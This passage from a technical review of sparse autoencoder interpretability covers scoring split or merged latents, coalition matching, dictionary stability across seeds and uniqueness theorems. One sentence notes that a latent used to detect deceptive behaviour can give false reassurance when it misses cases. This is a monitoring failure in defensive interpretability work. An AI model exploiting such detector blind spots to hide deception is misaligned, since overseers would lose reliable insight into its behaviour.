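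Training a decomposition with its unnecessary components sometimes left in discourages needless splitting. Suppose the network has one mechanism for mathematics, and a decomposition replaces it with separate copies for algebra, geometry and analysis. On an algebra text, the decomposition marks only the algebra copy as necessary. When training leaves the geometry and analysis copies in anyway, the combined output is too strong. A sparse autoencoder isn't tested this way, because its inactive latents always contribute zero.

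Bushnaq and colleagues tried the method on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Whether they gave it about 19,000 subcomponents or 156,000, only 6,500 to 7,000 were alive, or active at least once in a million tokens. Sparsity and accuracy stayed about the same. For comparison, they trained transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. The number of live latents in the transcoders grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

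They then counted how many parts of a small decomposition had more than one match in a version eight times as large, where a match meant a cosine similarity above 0.5. In a transcoder that handled one layer at a time, 57.0% of the latents had more than one match, compared with only 2.7% of the subcomponents.

The second comparison is less convincing than the first. When Bushnaq and colleagues reran their method with different random seeds, the average cosine similarity between a subcomponent's output direction and its best match was only 0.48, compared with 0.81 for the transcoder in its usual form. If many subcomponents have no match above 0.5, few can have two. It would be fairer to count multiple matches only among the parts that have at least one. The general pattern did, however, hold for thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7.

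The steady number of live subcomponents avoids this problem, and is good evidence that a decomposition need not keep splitting as it gets larger, at least in a small model. But the argument against needless copies relies on the network still working when unnecessary parts are removed, and a longer search for damaging combinations still broke this decomposition. Weights and activations may also divide differently. A network could process all mathematics with one mechanism and still produce activations that distinguish algebra from geometry, so a stable set of mechanisms would not make the finer latents wrong.

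### Signs of a harmless split

Coverage is the easiest property to check. Together, the narrower latents should respond to everything the general one would have covered. The topic example passes because its three latents find all 60 mathematics texts. The latents for capital and lower-case L come much closer to covering their letter together than either does alone. The "starts with S" latent doesn't respond to "short". A separate "short" latent does, but nobody looking for first-letter latents would think to include it, and there may be many more such exceptions. Such gaps matter most when someone uses a latent to detect something like deceptive behaviour, because an inactive latent then looks like evidence that the behaviour is absent. Checking the examples that activate a latent most strongly can reveal false alarms but not these omissions, so a coverage test needs labelled cases or a probe.

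People should also be able to describe how the narrower latents differ, and use that description to predict which one will respond to a new input. Latents split by capital or lower case pass this test, but the ten latents for name order do not. A description alone is weak evidence, because annotators also found patterns in most random directions in BERT. The network may still use a distinction that nobody thought to describe, like the one among base64 strings.

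The strongest sign that a split has found different features is that they have separate causal roles. If algebra and geometry are different features, swapping one latent's contribution for the other's should change what the network does with the text. If the swap makes no difference in any task, the split adds detail without explaining more of the network's behaviour. The result can depend on the task. For spelling, the "short" latent mattered only because it contained the general "starts with S" direction, but it may have a separate role when the network uses the word's meaning.

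## How should latents finer or coarser than the reference be scored?

Many feature-recovery scores match each concept to at most one latent, so Topic scores 0.67 on "mathematics" even though its three latents together cover the concept completely. One remedy is to count several latents together as a single match. The scorer then has to decide how many latents can be combined, and whether one broad latent can also match several narrower concepts.

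### Four rules for matching segments

Großkopf, Kundu and colleagues (2026), in *Redefining Instance Matching*, set out the options for image segmentation, with medical scans particularly in mind. An algorithm may outline one long structure in several pieces, or draw one outline around several touching cells. A predicted segment and a reference segment can match only if their IoU is above a threshold. Four rules then limit how many matches each can have:

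- One-to-one: each prediction and each reference item has at most one match.
- Many-to-one: several predictions can match the same reference item, but each prediction has at most one match.
- One-to-many: one prediction can match several reference items, but each reference item has at most one match.
- Many-to-many: there are no limits on either side.

The score is panoptic quality (PQ), a standard measure for images in which segments do not overlap:

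PQ = Σ IoU(P(g), g) / (TP + ½·FP + ½·FN)

The sum covers every reference item g that has a match, and P(g) is all of its matched predictions joined together. TP is the number of reference items with at least one match, FN is the number of reference items with no match, and FP is the number of predictions with no match. Because hits are counted by reference item, TP and FN always add up to the number of reference items. If each matched pair counted as a hit, Topic could score three hits on a list containing only "mathematics".

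PQ originally used a threshold of 0.5 and needed no matching rule. Two segments that don't overlap cannot each cover more than half of the same reference item, so no item could have two candidates. Latents in a dictionary can overlap, so an item can have more than one. If one latent is active on all mathematics and another only on English mathematics, their IoUs with "mathematics" are 1.00 and 0.60, both above the threshold.

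In the collection of 100 texts, treat each text as a pixel and set the threshold at 0.1:

| | One-to-one | Many-to-one | One-to-many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic against "mathematics" | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Coarse against the three subjects | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Topic's three latents have IoUs of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17 with mathematics. Under one-to-one matching, only the algebra latent counts as a match and the other two are false alarms, so PQ is 0.50/(1 + 1) = 0.25. Under many-to-one matching, the three latents together have an IoU of 1, with no false alarms. Coarse's single mathematics latent has the same three IoUs with the three subjects. One-to-many matching counts all three subjects as found but compares each with the whole mathematics latent, which gives (0.50 + 0.33 + 0.17)/3 = 0.33.

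These figures depend on the threshold. At 0.2, the analysis latent no longer qualifies, and Topic's many-to-one score falls to 0.83/1.5 = 0.56. At 0.4, only algebra qualifies, and the score returns to 0.25. Großkopf and colleagues therefore also average PQ over all thresholds from 0 to 1, which gives Topic 0.30 under many-to-one matching and 0.13 under one-to-one.

They exclude many-to-many matching because it can't separate splitting errors from merging errors. For example, both of Language's latents have an IoU above 0.1 with all three subjects, so many-to-many matching would link every latent to every subject. Each subject would then be split between two latents, and each latent would merge three subjects. They suggest comparing whole partitions in such cases instead.

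### Is merging worse than splitting?

To see how the rules behave in practice, Großkopf and colleagues scored four trained models on COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. They then split segments at random, each with a probability of one half, first in the predictions and then in the reference. The strongest model's scores for countable objects, out of 100, were:

| | One-to-one | Many-to-one | One-to-many |
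|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing split | 64.8 | 66.1 | 64.7 |
| Predictions split | 41.6 | 63.8 | 41.6 |
| Reference split | 41.0 | 41.6 | 45.9 |

The choice of rule hardly matters for the model's ordinary output. Many-to-one matching restores almost all of the score lost when the predictions are split, but one-to-many matching restores much less when the reference is split. If a latent covers exactly k separate concepts, its IoUs with them add up to 1, so it scores 1/k if every pair passes the threshold. This is also why Coarse scores only 0.33.

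The two cases should be treated differently because joining Topic's latents recovers mathematics exactly, but algebra can't be recovered from Coarse's one latent. A finer dictionary keeps the distinctions in the reference, while a coarser one loses some of them. Fully tolerating merged concepts would also reopen an old loophole. If the score compared each latent with the union of its matched concepts, a latent active on every text could score 1 against a list of concepts that together covered the whole collection.

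The size of the penalty is harder to defend. A dictionary containing only a perfect algebra latent would score 1/(1 + 1) = 0.50 against the three subjects, more than Coarse's 0.33, although it misses half of the mathematics texts. That ranking makes sense if the evaluation is meant to test the reference's distinctions, but not if the reference just happens to be detailed. Großkopf and colleagues acknowledge the asymmetry and attribute it to counting hits by reference item.

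### Building a coalition of latents

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, developed a many-to-one method specifically for latents. It starts from a label, such as "striped breast", and looks for a small group of latents that together are active on the images with that label. They call this group a coalition. A latent counts as on whenever its weight is above zero. The algorithm works as follows:

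1. Put all the cases with the label in a remainder. Start with an empty combined prediction and an empty coalition.
2. Find the latent whose active cases best match the remainder.
3. Remove that latent's cases from the remainder.
4. Add all its active cases to the combined prediction, which is then on wherever any chosen latent is on (a logical OR).
5. Compare the combined prediction with the original label. If the new latent has not raised the F1 score, leave it out of the coalition and stop.
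6. Otherwise, add the latent to the coalition and return to step 2, until the coalition reaches its maximum size.

Step 2 uses a version of F1 that can favour precision (P) over recall (R):

F_β = (1 + β²)·P·R / (β²·P + R)

The recommended value of β is 0.5 because precision matters more than recall when choosing each latent. Later latents can cover cases that an earlier one missed, but they can't remove its false positives.

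For the label "mathematics", the algorithm builds Topic's coalition in three rounds:

| Latent added | Mathematics texts still missing | F1 of the coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 30 | 0.67 |
| Geometry | 10 | 0.91 |
| Analysis | 0 | 1.00 |

The Language dictionary needs two latents, English and then French, and the Coarse dictionary needs one. All three dictionaries reach an F1 score of 1, which is the right result if the question is whether they can identify mathematics.

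Removing covered cases from the remainder matters because picking the latents with the best individual scores tends to select several that cover the same cases. Klotz and colleagues tried picking latents this way on COCO, with ten per label from a dictionary of 2,048, and the matching score was 0.16. Their algorithm, which could use up to ten latents per label, scored 0.40.

Adding latents with OR can only widen a coalition, so the method helps with latents that are finer than the label but not with coarser ones. Coarse still has an F1 score of 0.67 for algebra. OR also can't express a concept that requires two properties at once. Suppose a dictionary has separate latents for topics and languages, and the label is "English algebra". The algebra and English latents are both on for exactly the texts with that label, but the best coalition under OR is the algebra latent alone, with an F1 score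 of 0.75. Klotz and colleagues motivate their method with a striped belly that is split between a latent for stripes and one for bellies. Detecting a striped belly from those two latents requires AND. Their formula for the average score uses AND, but their algorithm uses OR. With AND, Topic's coalition for mathematics would never be on.

### Testing coalitions on edited images

Klotz and colleagues tested four types of sparse autoencoder, with 128 to 4,096 latents, on activations from the vision models CLIP and DINOv2. The images were bird photographs labelled for 312 attributes and COCO scenes labelled for 80 kinds of object. Each coalition could contain up to three latents.

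Larger dictionaries give the search more candidates, so even an untrained dictionary with random weights scores higher as it grows. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score that an untrained dictionary of the same size gets with the same matching method. After this correction, coalitions still beat single latents for every type of dictionary. Without it, a win would mean little when both methods choose latents by F1, because the coalition starts from the best single latent and adds another only if that raises its score. All the dictionaries still scored well below linear probes trained on the same activations.

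A good match can still be a coincidence of the photographs. In one dictionary, the four images that most strongly activated the latent matched to "sports ball" all involved tennis, but one contained no ball. To check for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image-editing model to create pairs of pictures that were meant to differ in only one respect. They kept 2,933 pairs of birds, in which a plain breast might become spotted, and 2,534 pairs of scenes, in which one kind of object disappears. A coalition is on if any of its latents is on, and the score is

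edit score = average change for the added attribute − average change for the removed attribute

The change is 1 if the coalition switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if it stays the same. A perfect score is 2 for the birds and 1 for the scenes, where the edits only remove things.

With CLIP, the two scores changed with dictionary size in these ways:

| Dictionary type | Birds: matching | Birds: edit test | Scenes: matching | Scenes: edit test |
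|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | peaks at 512 latents | similar to matching | rises, then levels off | rises, then falls |
| TopK | peaks at 2,048 | peaks early, then falls sharply | rises, then levels off | rises, then falls |
| JumpReLU | dips, then rises to 4,096 | roughly level | rises, then levels off | falls only at 4,096 |
| Matryoshka | peaks at 256 | similar to matching | rises, then levels off | peaks at 2,048 |

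For several types of dictionary, matching improved with size while the edit score got worse. The effect was clearest for TopK on the birds, and three of the four types showed a milder version on the scenes. Across all the dictionaries tested on the scenes, coalition matching and the edit score were almost uncorrelated. A larger dictionary apparently has more latents that occur alongside a label without responding to the labelled thing, and subtracting an untrained dictionary's score doesn't correct for them.

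The edit test counts a removal only if all of a coalition's latents switch off. This rule might also lower coalitions' scores, but it is unlikely to be the main reason for the decline, because single latents also got worse. For JumpReLU on the birds, only the single-latent edit score fell beyond 512 latents, not the coalition scores. The choice of vision model matters more. With DINOv2, the declines were generally milder, and the Matryoshka dictionaries' edit score on the birds was highest at the largest sizes.

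The edits were imperfect. In a blind check of bird pairs that had passed an automatic filter, reviewers rejected about 11%. Coalitions for attributes that should have stayed the same switched on or off in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes. Klotz and colleagues consider this low, but the rate for birds is substantial.

Some apparent errors came from the labels' level of detail. Of the four images that most strongly activated one coalition for "orange upperparts", three lacked that label because the birds were orange on their undersides. The coalition responded to a coarser property than the annotators had listed, and many-to-one matching gives no credit for that.

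### References arranged as a tree

A reference can include several levels of detail. Suppose it lists mathematics as well as algebra, geometry and analysis, and records that the last three are parts of the first. It is then possible to ask two separate questions: how well each latent matches its closest concept, and how well the dictionary covers each concept when coalitions are allowed. The average F1 scores are:

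| | Average over latents | Average over concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Topic | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Language | 0.66 | 0.61 |

Coarse's latent is correct, but the dictionary lacks detail. Language covers the concepts no better, and its latents match no concept on the list. A single score against the three subjects would not show this difference.

Most features in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic benchmark form trees, and its F1 score works much like the first column of the table. But the scores treat the features as a flat list, so they give no credit when three child latents together cover a parent.

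Part-aware panoptic quality does use the tree. It first matches whole objects, then replaces each object's IoU with an average over its labelled parts. Parts get no credit if the whole has no match. With one-to-one matching and a threshold of 0.5, none of Topic's latents matches mathematics, so three perfect parts would score zero. With many-to-one matching and a low threshold, they jointly match mathematics and all get credit. Großkopf and colleagues made this combination possible by separating the matching rule from part scoring, but their only examples are from medical imaging.

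### Training for several levels at once

Autoencoders can also be trained to keep both general and specific latents. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. The main dictionary had 65,536 latents. The first 2,048 had to reconstruct the activations on their own, as did the first 6,144, the first 14,336 and the first 30,720.

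This makes a general latent less likely to turn off when a more specific one is active. Take the earlier model in which mathematics has direction m, algebra adds direction a, and δ is the degree of absorption. Suppose the inner dictionary contains only the mathematics latent. On an algebra text, it returns (1 − δ)m instead of m + a, so the squared error is 1 + δ², which increases with absorption. If the loss for each dictionary also includes a sparsity penalty of λ (less than 1) per unit of weight, and the directions stay fixed, the total loss is lowest at δ = λ instead of δ = 1, so the optimum is partial rather than complete absorption. The calculation does not carry over directly to the main experiment, which limited the number of active latents instead of penalising their weights.

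In Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active latents, the nested dictionary had an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter test, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary. It needed an average of one latent per letter, while the ordinary dictionary needed three. The nested dictionary was slightly less accurate, explaining 70% of the variance compared with 72%. Bussmann and colleagues also report large gains on two tests of removing concepts, but *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* later found that scores on those tests could fall as an autoencoder trained, and recommended avoiding both.

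Results for nested dictionaries on synthetic data conflict. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that they had the best direction and activity scores of five designs. On the same benchmark, with 100 latents allowed to be active, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reported that they had the lowest direction score of four designs, 0.38 compared with 0.83 for TopK. The two papers used different training settings and matching rules, and 100 is about three times the true number of active features. But nested dictionaries also came last in the second paper with 20 active latents, so their advantage seems to depend on details of training.

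Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) studied partial absorption directly in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* They linked general "parent" latents to specific "child" latents in dictionaries trained on images. Their measures included how often the parent was active when its child was, how often it was at least as strongly active, and whether the strengths of parents and children rose together. If δ is 0.5 in the mathematics example, the first score is perfect, but the parent's weight on an algebra text is only half the child's. Nested dictionaries made it less common for a parent to be inactive when its child was active, but they still showed partial absorption. Most of the hierarchies in the study had little beyond two levels.

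A dictionary can be built as a hierarchy without its child latents being more specific in meaning than their parents. The autoencoder in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) gives general latents their own small autoencoders for finer details. Grandien and colleagues found that its parents and children were reliably active together, but their activation strengths were poorly correlated and hardly any of the children were more specific than their parents. A score based only on which latents are active together would miss both failures.

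### A price for each extra latent

Coalition matching is too easy if a coalition can contain any number of latents. A dictionary with one latent for every text could reach an F1 score of 1 on any label, using 60 latents for mathematics. Panoptic quality limits this with its matching threshold. At a threshold of 0.1, at most nine separate pieces can match the same concept, because each must cover more than a tenth of it.

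Klotz and colleagues instead use a fixed maximum of three latents per attribute, because the scores improved little beyond that. When they allowed up to 20, half of the bird attributes needed no more than five, and very few needed more than ten. They suspected that the dictionary had not properly learned those few.

Taking the maximum treats one latent and three as equally good. Subtracting a penalty of 0.05 from F1 for each latent after the first would distinguish them, giving Coarse 1.00, Language 0.95 and Topic 0.90 on "mathematics". Topic would still do better with its coalition than with its best single latent, which scores 0.67. The penalty reflects real extra work, because anyone who wants to monitor or remove the concept has to find and check every latent involved.

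Counting bits gives a rough guide to how many latents a coalition should include. Naming one latent out of 4,096 takes 12 bits, so naming three takes 36. Marking each of the 100 texts as mathematics or not takes 100 bits, so a coalition of three summarizes the label. Naming 60 latents takes 720 bits, which is worse than marking each text individually.

Any penalty for using extra latents will sometimes lower the score of a correct dictionary, such as one with separate latents for capital and lower-case L when the network really does represent them separately. Synthetic tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* suggest four latents per probe as a compromise. The best number depended on how many features made up the label, but four worked reasonably well in both cases tested, with a rank correlation between accuracy and the direction score of 0.76 for single features and 0.68 for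 combinations. A moderate limit is therefore safer when the number of features in a label is unknown, though reporting the score at several limits would avoid having to choose one.

### Does tolerance hide absorption?

Scoring latents as a coalition can also hide a fault. Suppose an algebra latent has completely absorbed the algebra cases of a mathematics latent, so the mathematics latent alone misses half of its texts. Together, the two still have an F1 score of 1 and a many-to-one PQ of 1, the same as Topic's three latents.

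Defenders of coalition matching can reply that the dictionary does contain the information, so a score for what is recoverable should count it. The gap between the coalition's score of 1 and the best single latent's 0.67 also still shows the fault, as long as both are reported. But Topic has the same gap, so the two scores can't distinguish absorption from an open split into three subjects.

Requiring each new latent to improve F1 by a minimum amount helps with small exceptions. If a "starts with S" latent misses only "short", and that word makes up 1% of the cases, adding a latent for "short" raises F1 by about 0.005. Klotz and colleagues' algorithm would accept the new latent if the coalition had room. The 0.03 minimum in the first-letter absorption test would exclude it, so the missed word could still count as absorbed.

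Large exceptions need a different check. Comparing parents and children within the dictionary may miss them, because Grandien and colleagues link latents that are often active together, and a completely absorbed parent is never active with its child. With a reference arranged as a tree, the scorer can find these exceptions by measuring the recall of the latent presented as "mathematics" separately for each subject. Here the recall is 1 for geometry and analysis but 0 for algebra.

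## How far do equally good decompositions disagree?

Accepting latents that are finer or coarser than the reference is fair only if a network has several good decompositions. If it has just one, the alternatives are errors, and a score should penalise them. Some researchers have tested whether networks have several by listing every explanation of a very small network, and others by training many dictionaries on the same activations. Their results seem to conflict, but most concern different models, dictionary sizes or definitions of when two latents are the same.

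### Every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Each network had two inputs, two hidden layers of k neurons, and one output for each logic gate it had to learn. In their main example, k was 3 and the network computed XOR, which is true when exactly one input is on. An explanation had to give a formula for XOR using simpler gates, such as AND and OR, and identify the neurons that carry out each step.

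One search started from the neurons. It went through the network's possible sub-networks, called circuits, and kept each one that still computed XOR perfectly by itself. It then looked for ways to label every neuron in each circuit with a gate whose output always matched the neuron's activity. The search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 valid labellings each, or more than 45,000 explanations in total.

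In the other search, they started from a formula and looked for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. To test a candidate, they ran the network on one input, copied the chosen neurons' activity into a run on another input, and checked whether the output changed as the formula predicted. They tried only two formulas and found 159 ways to assign a formula's intermediate values to neurons that passed every test, including some for each formula.

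As the network size k rose from 2 to 5, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from formulas. These medians exclude networks for which the search found nothing. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. The circuit figures are underestimates because the search skipped circuits that kept most of the network. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits.

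Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they simplify the same behaviour in the same way but give different formulas or different neurons. By this definition, some "incompatible" explanations are just different descriptions of the same facts. Their appendix lists all 24 labellings of one circuit in another XOR network. One of its first-layer neurons is most active when both inputs are off, less active when one is on, and least active when both are on. A gate has only two values, so the labelling has to put a cut-off somewhere among these three levels. The neuron can correctly be described as detecting "not both on" if the cut-off is low, or "neither on" if it is high. Other labellings differ only in what a gate would do with a combination of inputs that never occurs. Two of the four formulas that fit this network use the same neurons for the same two values, with on and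 off reversed.

Disagreements about location are more serious. A perfect circuit shows that certain neurons are enough to compute XOR, but two different groups of neurons can both be enough, so finding one doesn't tell us which group the full network relies on. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should also have to show why it can leave out the rest of the network, using causal tests. Their counts are therefore strong evidence that the usual tests are too weak to single out one explanation, but weaker evidence that thousands of explanations would pass better tests. They acknowledge that their networks are very different from large language models, though they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should explain why.

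### Different seeds, different dictionaries

Researchers can't list every possible dictionary for a language model, but they can train several and compare them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed, which sets the initial weights. Each latent has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose matched the latents of two dictionaries one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

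Two dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Pythia 160M, a small open language model, shared 42% of their latents. Two dictionaries of 131,072 latents for the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine dictionaries trained for the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and a written description predicted its activity well, but the latent paired with it from another run had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10. A single training run therefore misses many interpretable latents.

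Leask and colleagues got a very different figure when they compared GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size: 94% of latents had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Results from later studies also vary. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries for GPT-2 and counted how often each latent reappeared. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three dictionaries for the even smaller Pythia 70M. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports the agreement between five runs of a dictionary with only 15 latents.

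| Study | Model and number of latents | What counts as agreement | Latents that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,072 | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, 32,768 | As above | 42% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M, 8,192 | Decoder cosine of at least 0.7 in both of the other runs | 64% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 | Decoder cosine of at least 0.7 in another run, averaged over runs | 75% |
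| *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* | ORZ-7B, 15 | One-to-one partner with a cosine above 0.7 | 93% |
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, 768 to 98,304 | Decoder cosine above 0.7 in a dictionary of the same size | 94% |

Dictionary size explains part of the spread. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement fell as they added latents and rose with longer training. The type of autoencoder matters too. Leask and colleagues used the older kind, which has a sparsity penalty, while most of the others used TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k most active latents for each input. Raising k lowered agreement in Lim and colleagues' dictionaries, where 64% of latents were stable at k = 64, 56% at k = 128, and 3% at k = 256. Most latents at k = 256 were hardly ever active, but even among the rest, only about 16% were stable.

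Gerasimov and colleagues compared the two types at similar sparsity. In the older type, 81% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of runs, compared with 52% for TopK, but the older type explained less of the variance in the activations (83% compared with 89%). Greater stability does not always come with worse reconstruction, however. A third type, JumpReLU, explained 90% of the variance, the same as a TopK dictionary, but only 4% of its latents were unstable (reappearing in at most 5% of runs), compared with 12% for the TopK dictionary.

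It makes little difference whether latents are matched one to one or each is simply matched to its nearest latent. Paulo and Belrose tried both methods and found nearly the same matches, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. How a study summarises the matches matters far more. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs on average, but 52% of latents reappeared in nearly every run and 10% in almost none. A study could therefore accurately report the stability of the same dictionaries as 75% using the average, 52% counting only the latents that reappeared in nearly every run, or 90% counting all but those that reappeared in almost none.

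As training increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell and then levelled off at about 8%.

### Agreement that comes from the starting point

Two runs can also agree because they started with the same directions. Fel and colleagues introduced archetypal autoencoders in 2025 as a more stable design, in which each latent's direction has to stay close to a weighted average of reference points, which are the centres of clusters of activations. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out in *Ablating Archetypes* that every run used the same cluster centres as its initial directions, so the dictionaries were identical before training.

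To separate the effect of the starting point from that of the design, they gave an ordinary TopK autoencoder the same cluster centres to start from. The table gives the average cosine distance between matched latents in two runs, where 0 means identical dictionaries:

| | Image model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal autoencoder, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 |
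| Ordinary autoencoder, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

The ordinary autoencoder was more stable than the archetypal one when both had the same advantage. Brzozowski and Chung also gave archetypal autoencoders random starts and tracked the distance between runs as they trained. After 50 million tokens, the distance had fallen to about 0.35 for archetypal runs and about 0.17 for ordinary ones, so the archetypal constraint slowed convergence in this test. They used one layer of one language model and photographs from a single category, and did not try other training settings. The design might still help elsewhere, but the original comparison can't show that it does.

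They also found a problem with the measure. If all activations share a large average component, directions near that average have high cosine similarity even when they represent different things. The mean cosine similarity between pairs of the language model's cluster centres was 0.362, and it dropped to 0.002 once they subtracted the average.

The same concern applies to an earlier study that matched latents between neighbouring layers in Gemma Scope, a large public collection of dictionaries. Google DeepMind's researchers told Paulo and Belrose that they had used a single seed for every dictionary in the collection, so the study's success may depend partly on the shared seed. The seed studies in the table are fairer because they vary the starting weights, but at least three of them kept the data in the same order. Lim and colleagues expect this to make matches easier to find.

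Some of the disagreement between random seeds is a failure of training. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, generated artificial activations from known directions, so there was one right answer. With 3,072 directions, TopK autoencoders recovered them almost perfectly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98, but with 12,288 directions the average was 0.18. A method that finds the best weights for each input by optimisation, instead of predicting them with an encoder, recovered nearly all the directions in all 16 artificial settings. On activations from real vision and language models, it raised agreement between seeds by 17.6% over the average of six kinds of autoencoder. *Aligned Training* (2026), also by Brzozowski and Chung, reports better agreement from a simpler change that ties each latent's encoder direction to its decoder direction.

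In the artificial data, dictionaries that agreed more across seeds were also closer to the ground truth, with a correlation of 0.90 for their directions. This is a good reason to treat agreement as a sign of quality. But it can't show that real activations have a single correct decomposition, because the artificial data was built to have one.

### The same space, divided differently

Two dictionaries can have no latents in common and still describe the same part of the activations. Suppose a network uses three dimensions for a group of related features. One dictionary has latents along the three axes. Another has latents in these directions:

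(2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3

All three latents have length 1 and are at right angles, so they span the same three-dimensional space as the axes. But the highest cosine similarity between latents from the two dictionaries is 2/3, so no latents count as shared at a threshold of 0.7 and all of them do at 0.65. Removing the whole space from the activations has the same effect whichever dictionary a researcher used to find it.

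Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many unstable latents arise in this way. The directions of unstable latents filled the equivalent of 59 to 65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable latents. The main directions of the unstable set in one run also described the unstable sets in other runs well, even though the individual latents didn't match. They also built an artificial example with 100 features in 32 dimensions, where 80 features had their own directions and the other 20 lay in one plane. Autoencoders found the 80 in nearly every run, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

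The artificial example shows that crowding features into a small space is enough to make latents unstable. The evidence from GPT-2 is less direct. A set of directions that fills 60% of the dimensions is much larger than a plane, and two sets that large will overlap considerably anyway. There were also about five times as many stable latents as unstable ones, so the stable set would tend to fill more dimensions for that reason alone. Gerasimov and colleagues present the shared space as one cause of instability and do not claim it explains every unstable latent.

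Unstable latents also seem to matter less to the network. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing a group of stable latents from the reconstruction damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. So two dictionaries with many unmatched latents may still agree on most of what affects the model's output. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of automatic descriptions of unstable latents, compared with 11% for stable latents, which more often responded to phrases or broader meanings.

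If latents drift so easily within a shared space, some apparent matches might be different latents that happen to point in similar directions. Lim and colleagues checked this by comparing when matched latents were active. The median correlation was 0.90 for matched pairs and at most 0.03 for a latent and its second-best match, so most matches were genuine. Latents with many close neighbours in their own dictionary were more likely to reappear than isolated ones. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a crowded region leaves more ways to place the directions. Crowding was the best single predictor of stability they tried, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that shared spaces are always divided arbitrarily.

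### The case for one decomposition

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the idea that each network has a single correct dictionary. They assume that every activation is exactly a weighted sum of M fixed directions, with at most K of the weights above zero for any input. They proved that this dictionary is unique, apart from the order of its entries, if three conditions hold:

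- The directions are distinct enough that no weighted combination of up to 2K of them comes close to cancelling out.
- Every set of K features occurs together on some inputs, with strengths that vary freely instead of following a few fixed patterns.
- Any rival dictionary also rebuilds every activation exactly from sufficiently distinct directions, and is at least as economical in one of three ways. It has the same M and K, or it needs fewer than K active directions, or it has fewer than M directions in total and needs fewer than 2K active ones.

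The theorem's guarantee of uniqueness depends heavily on the second condition. In Leask and colleagues' example of coloured shapes, a dictionary with six latents and two active at a time was as accurate as one with nine latents and one active. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because no shape is both red and blue and the strengths never change. If an activation could be faintly blue but strongly square, a single "blue square" latent could not reconstruct it, and the nine-latent dictionary would fail. The correct decomposition is therefore unique only if the network's inputs vary enough to rule out the alternatives.

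Real dictionaries are too small to contain every feature and rebuild activations only approximately, so Peng, Kleinberg and Garg proved a second result for that case. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which feature i is active. A well-trained dictionary of m latents will contain every feature for which

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

T(m) is the sum of p over all features less common than the m-th most common one, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on m. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, so larger dictionaries should recover a growing set of the same features, starting with the most common. This assumes that the autoencoder allows exactly K active latents and that, for any two features, each sometimes occurs without the other. In a related theorem for parent and child features, the directions are no longer unique, but a large enough dictionary still has latents that are active on nearly the right inputs for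 both.

The guarantee is weak. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i², the number of features the guarantee covers grows only as the square root of the number of latents, so a dictionary would need 100 times as many latents to guarantee 10 times as many features. In simulations, autoencoders recovered far more features than the guarantee covers.

### Testing the theory

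Peng, Kleinberg and Garg trained TopK autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on two large embedding models, Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B and Google's Gemini Embedding 2, using data from 90 million texts. These models turn a whole text into one vector for tasks such as search.

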